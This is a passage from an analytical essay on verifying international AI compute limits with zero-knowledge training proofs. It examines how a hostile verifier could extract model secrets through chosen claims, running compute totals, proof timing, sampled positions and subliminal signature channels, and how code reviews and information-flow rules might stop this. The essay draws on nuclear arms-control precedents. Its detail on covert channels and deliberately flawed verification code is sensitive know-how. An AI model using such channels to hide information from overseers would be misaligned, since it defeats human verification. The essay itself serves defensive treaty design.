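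H is a hash function and ‖ means joining the pieces. Each root is the top of a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes that lets the Prover later prove what one entry contained without showing the others.

During training, the chips publish fingerprints of six intermediate results per layer at every step. Separate devices on the network cables fingerprint the traffic between machines, which makes it hard for the Prover to invent a run. When the Verifier challenges a step, the Prover runs it again and feeds the values into a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that proves a given program ran correctly on hidden inputs.

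The program in question is the checker, which reads the private specification, confirms that it matches the published fingerprint, and recomputes a random sample of the results. By default it samples 4,605 entries per matrix multiplication, so the probability of missing an error that affects 1% of the entries is 10⁻²⁰. The Verifier sees a proof, a set of fingerprints and the word "PASS".

The design is still a blueprint. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months and that verification would add roughly 2–10% to the cost of training. They cover only the initial training of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and leave mixtures of experts and reinforcement learning for later. Their riskiest open problem is proving that backpropagation, the calculation of how to adjust each weight, was done correctly for a full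 language model in the chips' own arithmetic, which no earlier work has done.

Using a single checker for all models prevents the Verifier from quietly adding a condition for one rival. But the checker can still expose information about a model's design, because it rejects any operation that is not on its list of supported types. A developer with an unusual kind of attention layer could comply with the compute limit and still be unable to produce a proof. The list is public, so the developer would notice before training, but asking for an extension would reveal much the same information as a failed proof. A Verifier with influence over the list could leave out an operation to see who asks for it.

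The design also reveals the number of layers, since anyone can count the fingerprints. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept this, expecting outsiders to infer only the layer count and the model's approximate scale. They note that developers already disclose both under the regulations the design is meant to serve. However, disclosing this information to one's own regulator is very different from disclosing it to a rival state.

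### Who chooses the function and the bound

A proof that the Prover followed its own specification doesn't show that it followed the treaty, so the design adds claims that the Prover publishes before training and includes in the commitment. Each has the form f(data) = y or f(data) ≤ y, where f is a public function of the committed data and y is a public value. The claims cover compute, training procedure and data content.

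| Claim | Proper choice | Hostile choice | What the Verifier learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | f = total operations, y = 10²⁶ | f = operations per token, y near a suspected value | Model size |
| Procedure | f = whether the run uses reinforcement learning, y = no | f = which optimiser or chip type the run uses | Part of the training recipe, or the hardware |
| Data content | f = share of the data flagged as weapons-related, y = treaty maximum | f = share flagged as computer code | Data mixture |

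Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have the Prover publish the claims, but do not say who drafts f or sets y. They describe the claims as "policy-relevant", so the choice would presumably fall to a regulator or the treaty parties. If a Prover must accept the Verifier's claims before it may train, the Verifier has chosen them, even if the Prover publishes them.

An equality claim, f(data) = y, is a yes/no question if the treaty fixes y in advance. But if the Prover has to fill in y, the claim reports the value of f, and a function that returns the hidden width would reveal it in one step. A reviewer should therefore refuse any claim that leaves y blank.

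A Prover can also reveal information through its own choice of y. The bounds are public, so a developer that commits to a y equal to its planned total of 4 × 10²⁴ operations reveals that total. It should use the treaty's figure instead.

#### The running compute total

The compute claim leaks information even when everyone chooses f and y properly. Each step proof carries a public running total of the operations so far:

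F(t) = F(t − 1) + F_step, with F(t) ≤ the committed maximum

Subtracting one total from the next gives the compute used in a single step. By the rule of thumb, this is 6 × 12 × L × h² × B, where B is the number of tokens processed per step. The Verifier knows L from the fingerprints, so

h = √( F_step / (72 × L × B) )

For a model with 80 layers and a hidden width of 8,192, trained on 4,194,304 tokens per step, the total rises by about 1.62 × 10¹⁸ each step. A Verifier that knows the number of tokens per step can calculate the width exactly. If it assumes only that this number is a power of two, it can narrow the 225 candidates to four: 4,096, 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768. It could also tell from the totals when the developer changes the number of tokens per step, which is part of the training recipe.

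The Prover could avoid this by keeping the running total hidden and proving only that it is below the limit. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses a related technique, homomorphic commitments, which allow arithmetic on hidden numbers. Its system can disclose coarse counts without showing which examples the developer used. A coarse total would be better than an exact one, but a compute treaty needs only proof that the total is below the limit.

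#### Procedure and data content

For procedure claims, the function reads the structure of the specification, which contains most of the developer's design secrets. A check for reinforcement learning may need only one field of the specification, but the neighbouring fields name the optimiser, the type of chip and the dimensions of every layer. The treaty could reduce the risk by listing the fields each function may read, though the Prover would still need to examine what the function does with them.

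Data-content claims depend on a sample, which creates a problem even with an honest classifier. The design takes random entries from the dataset, runs the classifier on them, and uses a standard statistical bound, Hoeffding's inequality, to draw a conclusion about the whole. The number of entries needed is

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

where ε is the margin of error and δ the accepted chance of a wrong conclusion. A margin of one percentage point with 99% confidence takes about 23,000 entries. Suppose the treaty allows 2% of the data to be of some restricted kind. To prove compliance at that confidence, the Prover needs a sample with no more than 1%. A dataset with 0.2% restricted material will almost certainly pass, and one with 1.5% will almost certainly fail, although both are legal. The verdict therefore reveals something about the data mixture.

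The parties could instead set the margin above the limit and pass any sample up to 3%. Nearly all compliant runs would then pass, but so would some that are slightly over the limit. A larger sample allows a narrower margin, but a margin of a tenth of a percentage point takes 2.3 million entries.

### Claims about the finished model

Some properties do not exist until training ends. For these, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe a variant that evaluates a claim f(X) = y once, on the final weights and the completed record. Their examples are the norms of the final weights (measures of their overall size) and benchmark performance measured by a public evaluator.

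This variant gives a hostile Verifier more opportunity to extract secrets. The original claims are part of the commitment, so nobody can add a claim after training starts without changing the fingerprint. The variant has no comparable deadline, so unless the treaty sets one, the Verifier can study the entire public record, including the layer count and compute totals, before deciding what to ask.

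The Verifier could also use both examples to extract secrets. The so-called "zero norm" counts the entries that are not zero, so for the final weights it would be roughly the number of parameters. For a model with 80 layers and 64.4 billion parameters, the rule of thumb then gives a width of 8,192. A benchmark is reference data, and the Verifier could include passages that test whether the model was trained on a particular source. The parties can prevent both leaks by fixing the function, the test material and the passing score before training, even though the Prover cannot calculate the result until later.

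### What the privacy claim covers

The paper aims for computational zero knowledge for the proofs in one audit session, taken one after another, which is a narrower claim than "the Verifier learns nothing". Under this property, a Verifier with realistic computing power, whatever it knew beforehand, learns nothing about the secret data from the proofs beyond what is already in the public record.

That record contains the initial commitment, the public training settings, the length of the run, the fingerprints, the network tags, the sizes of the proofs, the sampled positions once the Verifier reveals them, and the final decision to accept or reject. The training settings include the schedule, so part of the recipe is public from the start. The protection also doesn't cover the public bounds and running totals.

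The claim also assumes that the hash function is ideal and that the secret key in the network devices stays hidden from the Verifier. It does not cover audits that run at the same time, compromised network devices, or side channels, which are accidental signals such as timing. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues admit that parts of the argument depend on "folklore", and they do not give a concrete security level for the whole system.

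The time a proof takes could reveal the width in practice. The paper estimates that proving one sampled matrix multiplication takes about 14 seconds on 1,024 chips for a width of 16,384. The same estimation method gives about 8 seconds for a width of 8,192. In one version of the protocol, a late proof counts as a rejection, so a tight deadline would test whether the width is above a certain size. The Prover can defend itself by using more chips, or by always answering at the deadline.

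### Random samples and chosen samples

The paper describes two ways to select what the Verifier examines. In the main protocol, the Verifier picks the training step, and its choice may depend on fingerprints that the Prover has already published. The more formal version in the appendix uses a seed, a secret number that determines all the sampled positions. The Verifier commits to the seed before training and reveals it only after signing the final entry in the record. Because the Prover doesn't know the positions during training, it cannot avoid them when it cheats. The commitment also prevents the Verifier from changing the positions after seeing the record. If 1% of the steps are false, a sample of 1,000 has about a 4 in 100,000 chance of missing them all.

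In a plain consistency check, the choice of step should reveal nothing about an honest Prover, because every step passes. But when the check tests a claim about data content, and the developer stores its dataset source by source, a Verifier that chooses the entries can measure each source separately. Random selection limits the Verifier to an average over the whole dataset.

Compute claims also need far fewer samples than other claims. Hiding extra compute takes a larger model, more data or more steps, and each leaves a distinct trace in the fingerprints or the network traffic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking a compute limit costs $15,000–25,000 for a large run, while 500 to 1,000 random checks of whole steps cost $7–14 million. Under a treaty that covers only compute, a Verifier that asked for thousands of additional samples would have to explain why it needed them.

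One weakness remains because the Verifier still picks the committed seed. A Verifier that knew roughly how the dataset was laid out could privately try many seeds and commit to the one that selected the positions it most wanted to see. To prevent this, both sides could generate the seed together. Coin-flip protocols let two parties who distrust each other produce a random number. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses them wherever its equipment for monitoring data centres needs a random number, and they would also suit the choice of seed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mention a public source of randomness as another option.

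Even random positions can reveal the width if the record lists them as ordinary column numbers. The columns of a layer's output run from 1 to h. Among 4,605 random columns from a model with a width of 8,192, the largest will almost certainly be above 8,064, the next lower candidate, so the Verifier can find the width by rounding up to the nearest multiple of 128. If the Verifier picks the numbers itself, it can ask for column 10,000 and see whether the program returns an error. The paper doesn't explain how the sampler deals with secret dimensions. The Verifier could instead supply large random numbers that the checker converts into valid positions inside the proof, without reporting those positions. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* already hides the positions of its samples.

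*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a proposal at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), also relies on random selection. It aims to catch secret workloads. All traffic from the Prover's computers passes through a Verifier-owned device that records commitments to the encrypted data. The Verifier occasionally selects an output at random, and the Prover must show that a "policy-compliant computation" on the recorded inputs predicts it well. A better prediction leaves less room to smuggle out the results of undeclared work. The Prover can repeat the computation inside an enclosure the Verifier controls, the Verifier can repeat it inside one the Prover controls, or the Prover can supply a zero-knowledge proof.

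Random selection stops the Verifier from picking revealing outputs, but somebody still has to define the compliant computation. If the Verifier defines it, it could propose a computation that uses a particular method for generating text and see whether it predicts the Prover's outputs. Reporting the exact quality of the prediction would show the Verifier how closely its guess matched the Prover's real system. Reporting only whether the prediction reached an agreed level would reveal less, provided that every permitted way of running a model can reach that level.

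## Reviewing verification code before both sides approve it

Two rivals who will rely on the same program have to review it for different reasons. In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) distinguish "certification", in which the inspected party makes sure that the equipment will not release its secrets, from "authentication", in which the inspecting party makes sure that the results are accurate. The paper is about warhead inspections, but the distinction also suits AI checks, where the Prover would certify the code and the Verifier would authenticate it.

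In most inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the inspectorate designs and builds the equipment, and the host examines it afterwards. MacArthur and colleagues prefer joint development, in which either side can veto the design and neither may add a "black box", a part the other does not fully understand. Most of their 14 design principles, such as simplicity and minimal functionality, serve both sides. MacArthur and colleagues assume that both sides want the agreement to succeed. A party that wanted it to fail could use the veto to block every check.

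### A review in five steps

Applied to the check on the 10²⁶ limit, a Prover's review has five steps.

1. State the rule in words before reading the code: "No training run may use 10²⁶ operations or more." If part of the program does nothing to test that sentence, the reviewers should ask the Verifier to remove it.
2. Derive the compliant set. It contains every combination of layers, width and training tokens that stays under the limit, with any data mixture and any architecture. The reviewers should list the unusual designs in particular, because the programmer is most likely to have forgotten those.
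3. Trace every secret input to every output. The outputs include the verdict, error messages, log files, the running time and the signature on the result. Hidden width should affect only the verdict, and only through the estimate of total compute. An error message for wide models gives it a second route.
4. Justify each constant. In the rule of thumb, the 12 comes from the weights in a standard layer: 4h² in the attention part and 8h² in the feed-forward part, which has two matrices of size h × 4h. The 6 comes from the operations per weight for each token, about two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust it. No such derivation would produce 154.
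5. Run the code on many different compliant models and see whether any verdict differs.

The fourth step can also expose honest mistakes. Suppose a developer uses feed-forward matrices of size h × 2h. Each layer has 8h² weights instead of the 12h² the program assumes, so the program overstates the compute by half. A run that used 7 × 10²⁵ operations would count as 1.05 × 10²⁶ and fail, and the verdict would reveal something about the feed-forward layers. The program could avoid this by counting the weights listed in the specification instead of estimating them from the width.

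AI checks are much easier to test than warhead inspections. MacArthur and colleagues point out that a realistic test of a warhead detector needs several kilograms of weapons-grade material, inside a facility that the host controls. Testing a compute check only takes files describing models, which the reviewers can make up. At 80 layers and 10 trillion tokens, the clean program passes all 225 widths from the earlier example, while the version with 154 in place of the 6 fails 192 of them.

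A narrower condition is harder to find. If the program reacts only to a width of exactly 8,192, then 1,000 tests with randomly chosen widths have about a 1% chance of missing it. Trying all 225 widths would catch it, but reviewers cannot try every combination of width, layer count and exact number of tokens. Narrow conditions are also less useful to the Verifier. If it considers all 225 widths equally likely, asking about one of them gives it about 0.04 bits on average, compared with almost one bit from a question that splits them in half. Narrow conditions are more dangerous when the Verifier already strongly suspects a particular width and wants to confirm it.

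Software can help reviewers read and test the code. White (2008), in *Tools for Authentication*, defines the reviewer's task as determining that a program "performs only its intended purpose" and does so correctly and reliably for years. White recommends that experienced computer scientists inspect the code, with automated tools to highlight suspicious parts. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Using Fuzz Testing to Detect Software Tampering* describes a project that feeds a wide range of inputs to arms-control monitoring software and tracks which parts of the program each input reaches. The tracking makes a special case for one width easier to find, because ordinary inputs don't run that part of the code.

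### The missile count of 1978

Few reviewers would suspect that a digital signature could carry secrets. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a protocol the United States was considering in 1978 that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, found that the protocol's signatures could hide extra information.

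*Nuclear Command and Control*, a textbook chapter, describes a plan in which trucks would move 100 missiles at random among 1,000 silos, so a Soviet first strike would have to destroy every silo. A Soviet sensor in each silo would report a single bit indicating whether it held a missile, with a signature to show that the report was genuine. Ten more bits would be enough to identify any silo, since ten bits have 1,024 combinations.

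*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes the simplest form of the trick. The equipment has two secret encryption keys, and a message encrypted with either one decrypts to the same text. The host decrypts the message and finds only the agreed report. The receiver knows both secret keys and can tell which one the equipment used, so the choice of key conveys a hidden 0 or 1. In two later signature schemes that Simmons analysed, the hidden message could be as long as the open one.

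Some of the background is uncertain. In a 2018 ScienceBlogs account, Klaus Schmeh connects the protocol to the SALT II arms treaty, but a reader objected that SALT II did not require any cut in Minuteman missiles. Schmeh suggests that Simmons may have confused the Minuteman with the MX missile. Schmeh also could not reconstruct the original method, partly because Simmons's account relies on old notes that Simmons no longer understood. These doubts don't affect the 1985 paper, which sets out the principle in full.

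In Schmeh's account, the experts had approved the protocol before it reached Sandia for work on the hardware. The National Security Agency thought Simmons's method would work in theory but be easy to prevent in practice. The United States never used the protocol, and Simmons attributed this to its cost.

An AI check could have the same weakness if the Verifier supplies the software that signs the verdict. Many signature schemes use a new random number for each signature. If the software could read the hidden width, it could try random numbers until eight chosen bits of the signature encoded the width's position among the 225 candidates. This would take about 256 attempts on average, a tiny fraction of a second, and the signed message would still contain only "PASS".

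*Nuclear Command and Control* recommends a signature scheme with no random choices, so that each message has only one valid signature. The parties could also keep the secret files away from the signing software and give it only the verdict. Zero-knowledge proofs need random numbers, so a Prover should generate them itself, with software it trusts.

In the silo protocol, the question was proper but the reply carried a hidden message. Reviewers can prevent hidden messages by restricting the form of the output, without knowing much about how the program reached its verdict. This restriction doesn't stop a compute check with a false constant, because its one-bit reply answers a hidden question about the model's width. To find that question, reviewers have to examine the calculation itself.

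### Innocent-looking code for checking warheads

The calculation is hard to review because its code can hide deliberate flaws. The Underhanded C Contest (2015) challenged programmers to write C code that looks trustworthy but secretly misbehaves. That year's task, set with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, was to write a program for an information barrier. The program had to compare a warhead's radiation pattern with a reference and return only yes or no. It had to work correctly in ordinary use but accept a fake under conditions that the inspected country could arrange. Entrants earned more points for short, readable code and for flaws that could pass as honest mistakes.

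*Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016) reports that the organisers received more than 40 entries. About a third used the same trick, making the program produce an invalid number, for example by dividing zero by zero. In C and many other languages, a test of whether such a number is above or below a threshold always returns "false". A program that rejects a warhead only when its score is below the threshold will therefore accept one with an invalid score.

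The compute check in the previous section returns FAIL if the estimate is at or above the limit and PASS otherwise, so an invalid estimate would pass. A Verifier's reviewers should insist that the program return PASS only if the estimate is below the limit, and FAIL in every other case.

The winner, Linus Åkesson, needed only 66 lines of code. Åkesson (2016) invites readers of *Faking Fissile Material* to look for the flaw before opening a separate explanation. The flaw was, broadly, a mismatch between two files in how the program stores numbers, and each file looked correct on its own. Craver writes that nothing else in the code looks even slightly suspicious.

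Reviewers should examine the complete program, including how its parts fit together. Guidelines by Geelhood (2001) recommend a software package that would make this possible, with commented source code, build instructions, explanations of the algorithms and copies of the compilers (the tools that turn source code into a working program). They also recommend simple, concise software without unnecessary functions.

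Other entries misbehaved when something about the computer changed, such as the system clock, the owner of a log file or the number of available processors, and one misbehaved after repeated tests. Inspection experts told the organisers that they could not completely rule out such tampering, because of who has physical custody of the machines. Reviewers tracing a program's inputs should therefore include the clock, the hardware and any data left over from earlier runs. Resetting the machine before each check removes the leftover data.

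The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges for Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* concluded that there were no standards for writing and reviewing arms-control verification code, and no consensus on how best to develop trusted software.

The contest was about flaws that help the inspected country cheat. These may be harder to find by testing than hidden questions, because a cheating country can build a fake with the one strange property that triggers the flaw. An inspector can't control an honest Prover's model in this way, so a hidden question has to react to designs that developers actually use, and reviewers would test those designs first.

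### Naming what the program may release

Some of this review can be automatic. "Delimited release", the security property behind the "escape hatches" described earlier, comes with rules that software can check before a program runs. If e is the only expression that the programmer has named for release, Sabelfeld and Myers count the program as secure when, for all secrets x and y and the same public inputs,

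e(x) = e(y) implies output(x) = output(y)

If e is the statement "this run complies", delimited release requires all compliant runs to get the same output, as the same-verdict test does. It also requires all violating runs to get the same output, which the same-verdict test does not. It therefore rules out the predicate "compliant OR width above N", which passes violating runs wider than N and fails the other violators. Like the same-verdict test, it would still accept a program that passes every run.

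The idea resembles Cohen's 1978 definition, which divides the possible secrets into groups and forbids a program from distinguishing between members of the same group. Sabelfeld and Myers's version is easier to enforce because the permitted expression is part of the program's text.

A program that may release only a named expression can still leak other secrets if it changes the values in that expression first. Sabelfeld and Myers give the example of a program that may release the average salary of a group. An attacker copies one employee's salary over all the others, so the average equals that person's salary. In a compute check, the program could replace the token count with a huge number whenever the width is above 8,192, then release the normal comparison with the limit. Sabelfeld and Myers call this a laundering attack. Their rules prevent it by rejecting any program that changes a variable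 and later uses it in a released expression.

Those rules would reject even the clean compute check as it stands, because it calculates `compute` before releasing the comparison. The programmer would have to write the released expression directly in terms of the original files:

```
release(
    fingerprint(spec, data) == commitment and
    6 * 12 * spec.layers * spec.width**2
      * count_tokens(data) < 1e26 )
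```

This makes the review much shorter. Once software has confirmed that nothing else affects the output, the reviewers can concentrate on this expression and the two functions it uses. They still have to read these themselves, because the rules would also accept the expression with a 154 in it. Software can confirm that a program releases only what it declares, but people have to compare that declaration with the treaty.

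The definition also has a gap because it compares only runs that finish. A program that loops forever when the width is above 8,192 satisfies it, but the Verifier would learn whether the width is above 8,192 from whether the machine replies. The parties can close this gap by setting a time limit, after which the machine reports a fail, and by releasing every verdict at the same fixed time.

### Keeping the Verifier's hands off the question

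Delimited release covers what a program discloses, but not who controls the disclosure. The electronic wallet described earlier is secure by this definition, even though an attacker who sets the prices can learn the balance by running the program repeatedly.

A compute check has the same problem if the Verifier enters the limit before each run. Each run would release only whether the total is below that limit, just as the program declares, but nine runs would be enough to find a total between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ to within about 1%.

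Zdancewic and Myers proposed "robust declassification" to deal with this kind of influence. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic adapted it to ordinary programming languages in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*. An attacker must not be able to affect what information the program releases, or whether it releases any, so someone who interferes with the program learns no more than someone who only watches it. To enforce this, programmers label each piece of code and data as trusted or untrusted, and software checks that nothing untrusted can influence a release.

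In a treaty check, anything the Verifier can still change after approval should count as untrusted. This could include the limit, the conversion factors, the test passages, the list of forbidden fingerprints and the choice of which data to sample. It also includes the commitment, which the program should read from the Prover's published record. If the Verifier could enter its own fingerprint instead, it could submit the fingerprint of a guessed specification and see whether it matched.

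Myers and colleagues recognise that a complete ban on outside influence is often impractical, so they allow "endorsement", an explicit step that upgrades an untrusted value to a trusted one. Under a treaty, the Prover could endorse a sampling seed after both sides had helped generate it. Each endorsement would appear in the program's text, so reviewers would know exactly where the Verifier still has some influence.

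The two properties detect different changes to the compute check:

| Change | Does delimited release detect it? | Does robust declassification detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Approved code uses 154 instead of 6 | Only if the permitted expression comes from the treaty | No, the constant is fixed |
| Approved code returns an error for wide models | Yes | No, the condition is fixed |
| Approved code changes the token count for wide models | Yes | No, the condition is fixed |
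| The Verifier enters the limit for each run | No, the code names this comparison | Yes |
| Approved code never finishes for wide models | No | No, the condition is fixed |

Myers and colleagues do not consider robustness a complete answer. They say it is hard to state precisely what a system may release, and even harder to show that it releases nothing more.

### What review cannot settle

No general method can decide, for every program, whether two inputs will always give the same output. Automatic tools therefore have to be cautious, and they reject some safe programs. Sabelfeld and Myers acknowledge this about their own rules. *Decentralized Delimited Release*, which extends the idea to parties who do not trust each other, describes a monitor that also blocks some secure runs. If a tool rejects treaty code, the programmer should only have to write something simpler, because a compute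 limit does not need complicated software.

Some proposed checks are too general to review this way. For example, the approved program might run any script the Verifier supplies, or give an AI agent access to the files and follow its pass-or-fail judgement. The reviewers could analyse the program that loads the script, or the software around the agent, but the script or the agent's instructions would determine what is checked. A Prover that approved such a program would therefore be letting the Verifier choose what to check later. The reviewers would have to review each script separately, and they could not list everything an agent might do.

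A data rule may need a check that uses a neural network as a classifier, and such a check is harder to review. Nobody can justify a classifier's millions of weights one by one, as they could the 6 in the compute formula. Delimited release doesn't help much, because the permitted expression would be "this classifier flags less than 2% of the data", which leaves the weights unexplained.

Even a classifier built in good faith can reveal the data mixture. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary web text and 3% of computer code, and the treaty allows it to flag up to 2% of the data. If a dataset with no forbidden material is 30% code and 70% web text, the classifier flags 0.97% of it and the dataset passes. If a similar dataset is 70% code and 30% web text, the classifier flags 2.13% and the dataset fails. Reviewers can find this problem by measuring the error rate separately for code, medical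 text, different languages and other permitted material.

Reviewers are much less likely to notice that someone has deliberately trained a classifier to react to a particular publisher's articles or an unusual phrase, because they can't test every possible text and may not think of the right one. Joint training would reduce this risk. Both sides could agree on the examples and the training program, train the classifier separately from the same starting point, and confirm that they get identical weights. Each side would still have to examine the examples, because a biased set would give both the same biased classifier.

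A review also cannot reliably determine intent. The contest rewarded flaws that looked like innocent mistakes, and a wrong constant in a compute check could be an honest mistake. The parties should therefore agree that a reviewer can reject code by producing two compliant models that get different verdicts, without having to accuse anyone of planting the fault.

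## Choosing properties and thresholds for the treaty list

Code reviewers compare a program with the treaty, so they won't object to a revealing question if the treaty includes it. Negotiators have to catch such questions when they draw up the treaty's list of predicates and thresholds that a Verifier may use.

Nuclear arms control offers the best precedents, but the negotiators' reasoning is often missing from the record. In *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes*, Göttsche and Kirchner (2014) found little published on why negotiators chose particular properties. Engineers tend to take the choice as given. In *Designing minimum functionality AMS hardware*, for example, Karpius and Williams (2021) assume that diplomats have already settled the measurements and thresholds.

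### The Trilateral Initiative's three attributes

In the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on a way to put material from nuclear weapons under permanent international monitoring. Some of this material was plutonium still in the form of warhead parts, so an ordinary measurement would have revealed design secrets.

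Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, recalls that the parties first looked for an instrument that could not pick up anything classified. They didn't find one. Instead, they agreed to take sensitive measurements behind an information barrier and show the inspectors only whether each item had three "attributes":

- The item contains plutonium.
- The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1.
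- The mass of plutonium is above an agreed minimum.

The ratio separates weapons-grade plutonium from the plutonium that power reactors produce. According to Shea, the plutonium in both countries' weapons contains at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, so one public threshold could be used for both arsenals. The parties had no such threshold for mass. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, wrote that the minimum mass was still undefined and would "most likely be inventory specific". Shea describes it as a figure set for each facility.

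The list was this short because the parties limited what they wanted to prove. They considered four levels of verification, from accepting only unclassified material to following warheads from the moment they left their missiles. They chose the second level, at which the IAEA would accept classified items without trying to confirm that they were warhead parts. Confirming a specific warhead model would have required checks that revealed far more.

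They also thought that if a country could take back about 1% of the monitored stock, this might signal a strategic change. This working threshold for a significant violation was never official, but it guided how many items the inspectors would sample.

Nobody ever used the list in a real inspection. The parties were close to a model agreement in November 2001, but Shea writes that the new Bush and Putin administrations halted the work. The Trilateral Initiative therefore shows what negotiators were willing to put on a list, but not how well it would have worked.

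### Six attributes for a Russian delegation

In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos showed a Russian delegation a system with a longer list of attributes. White (2012), in *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems*, reports that it checked six in about an hour, on unclassified plutonium samples and on a real nuclear weapon component.

| Attribute | Threshold | On the Trilateral list? |
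|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | Present | Yes |
| Ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 | Below 0.1 | Yes |
| Plutonium mass | Above 500 grams | Yes, with the minimum left open |
| Age since chemical separation | Separated before January 1997 | No |
| Chemical form | Not an oxide | No |
| Symmetry along an axis | Within 15% | No |

PNNL, a US national laboratory, listed the same six attributes, with the same cut-off date for age, in a draft specification for Russia's Mayak storage facility. A follow-up specification, *Technical SoW for the AMS with IB* (MacArthur et al., 2001), dropped age and symmetry.

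A longer list gives an inspector more confidence but is harder to agree on. In *Benefits of a “Presence of Fissile Material” Attribute for Warhead Confirmation*, MacArthur and Hauck (2013) argue that negotiations often become less likely to succeed as the attributes grow in number and become more complicated to measure. They suggest checking only that fissile material is present.

### What a threshold discloses before any test

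A host country would be very unlikely to choose a test that its own component would fail. The symmetry threshold therefore implied, before any measurement, that the American component was symmetrical to within 15%.

The mass threshold gave away less, because it was already unclassified that every American pit (the core of a warhead) containing plutonium has at least 500 grams of it. *The Attribute Measurement Technique*, by MacArthur, Langner and colleagues, reports that a Russian-built system demonstrated in 2009 used a minimum of 2 kilograms, but doesn't explain the number. If a country set such a minimum because every item in a particular store was heavier than that, inspectors would learn this from the threshold. If the store held only one type of component, they would learn a fact about that weapon's design.

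Weapons researchers have warned for years that the choice of attributes can itself reveal sensitive information. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2018) point out in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* that attributes have to describe real warheads and so "may constitute sensitive information themselves". MacArthur, Hauck and Smith (2013) write in *Confirmation of Nuclear Treaty Limited Items* that the reason for choosing an attribute must also be non-sensitive.

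A broad threshold protects secrets better, but a fake can pass it more easily. Hecla and Danagoulian (2017) argue in *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* that attributes broad enough to protect secrets will miss many kinds of hoax. They put the critical mass of a weapons-grade pit at about 6 kilograms. Someone with that much plutonium could cut it into eleven pieces that each exceed the 500-gram minimum, and every piece would pass the three Trilateral checks. If the minimum were 2 kilograms, the same plutonium would make only two pieces that pass.

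Whether this matters depends on the treaty. If the parties get credit for each warhead they dismantle, eleven lumps could earn credit for eleven warheads. The purpose of the Trilateral Initiative was to place weapons plutonium under monitoring, and the same lumps would have placed 6 kilograms of it there.

Some thresholds are low for practical reasons. Göttsche and Kirchner suggest that the Americans may have picked 500 grams so that real warheads would still pass if undeclared shielding lowered the reading. They recommend measurement methods that depend less on shielding and shape, which would allow thresholds closer to the true values and make it harder to pass off a fake. But a closer threshold would also reveal more about the warhead, so even with better instruments, catching fakes would conflict with protecting secrets.

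### Comparing an item with a trusted reference

The main alternative is to compare each item with a reference object, or "template", that both sides accept as genuine. According to *On Attributes and Templates for Identification of Nuclear Weapons in Arms Control* (Kane, Lemley and colleagues, 2000), a big advantage of this method is that the parties don't have to agree on acceptable values, because the exact values stay inside the equipment. The comparison can therefore be very strict, and it can include properties such as a component's dimensions, for which unclassified talks could not produce a useful range.

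The difficulty is knowing that the reference is genuine. Hecla and Danagoulian propose that inspectors make a surprise visit to a missile site and pick a warhead at random as the reference, reasoning that a country's deterrent depends on having real warheads on its missiles. MacArthur, Hauck and Smith point out that a fake reference would undermine every comparison made with it, whereas each attribute test is independent. If the parties store the reference data, they also have to guard those secrets together for years. Kane and colleagues think the best system might combine the two methods, with quick attribute checks on some items and strict comparisons to settle anomalies.

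A reference object reduces the number of thresholds to negotiate, but somebody still has to choose what to compare. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) built a device from about 500 simple electronic parts. It counts only neutrons that arrive within set time windows, each corresponding to a range of neutron energies that particular isotopes absorb. The device distinguished highly enriched uranium, standing in for a genuine warhead, from depleted uranium, standing in for a fake. The researchers expect treaty negotiators to fix the windows in advance, much as they would fix a list of attributes.

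In AI, a comparison works well for checking whether two files are the same. Suppose a treaty requires developers to release only models that have passed a safety test. The Verifier can check that the fingerprint of the released weights matches that of the tested weights. Every compliant developer passes, regardless of its model's internals.

A comparison is much less useful for checking a training run, because legal runs have no common design to match. And if the Verifier supplied the reference, it could test a guess about the Prover's whole design, just as it could by entering its own fingerprint in a compute check. The treaty should therefore allow comparisons only between files that the Prover itself has committed to.

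### Public and tailored compute thresholds

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known public threshold. Article 51, in the text published by ai-act-law.eu, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can change the number to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were about to pass the threshold. The Act was amended in 2026 and will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that October. Anyone borrowing the figure for a treaty would need to check that it is still current.

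A number like this reveals little about any one developer, because it is the same for everyone and does not come from a rival's files. But the European threshold triggers extra duties rather than limiting compute, so models on both sides of it can be legal. If a treaty copied this threshold and the Verifier checked whether "compute is above 10²⁵", compliant runs above and below it would get different verdicts. A better predicate would be "compute is at most 10²⁵, or the developer has carried out the extra duties", which every compliant run satisfies.

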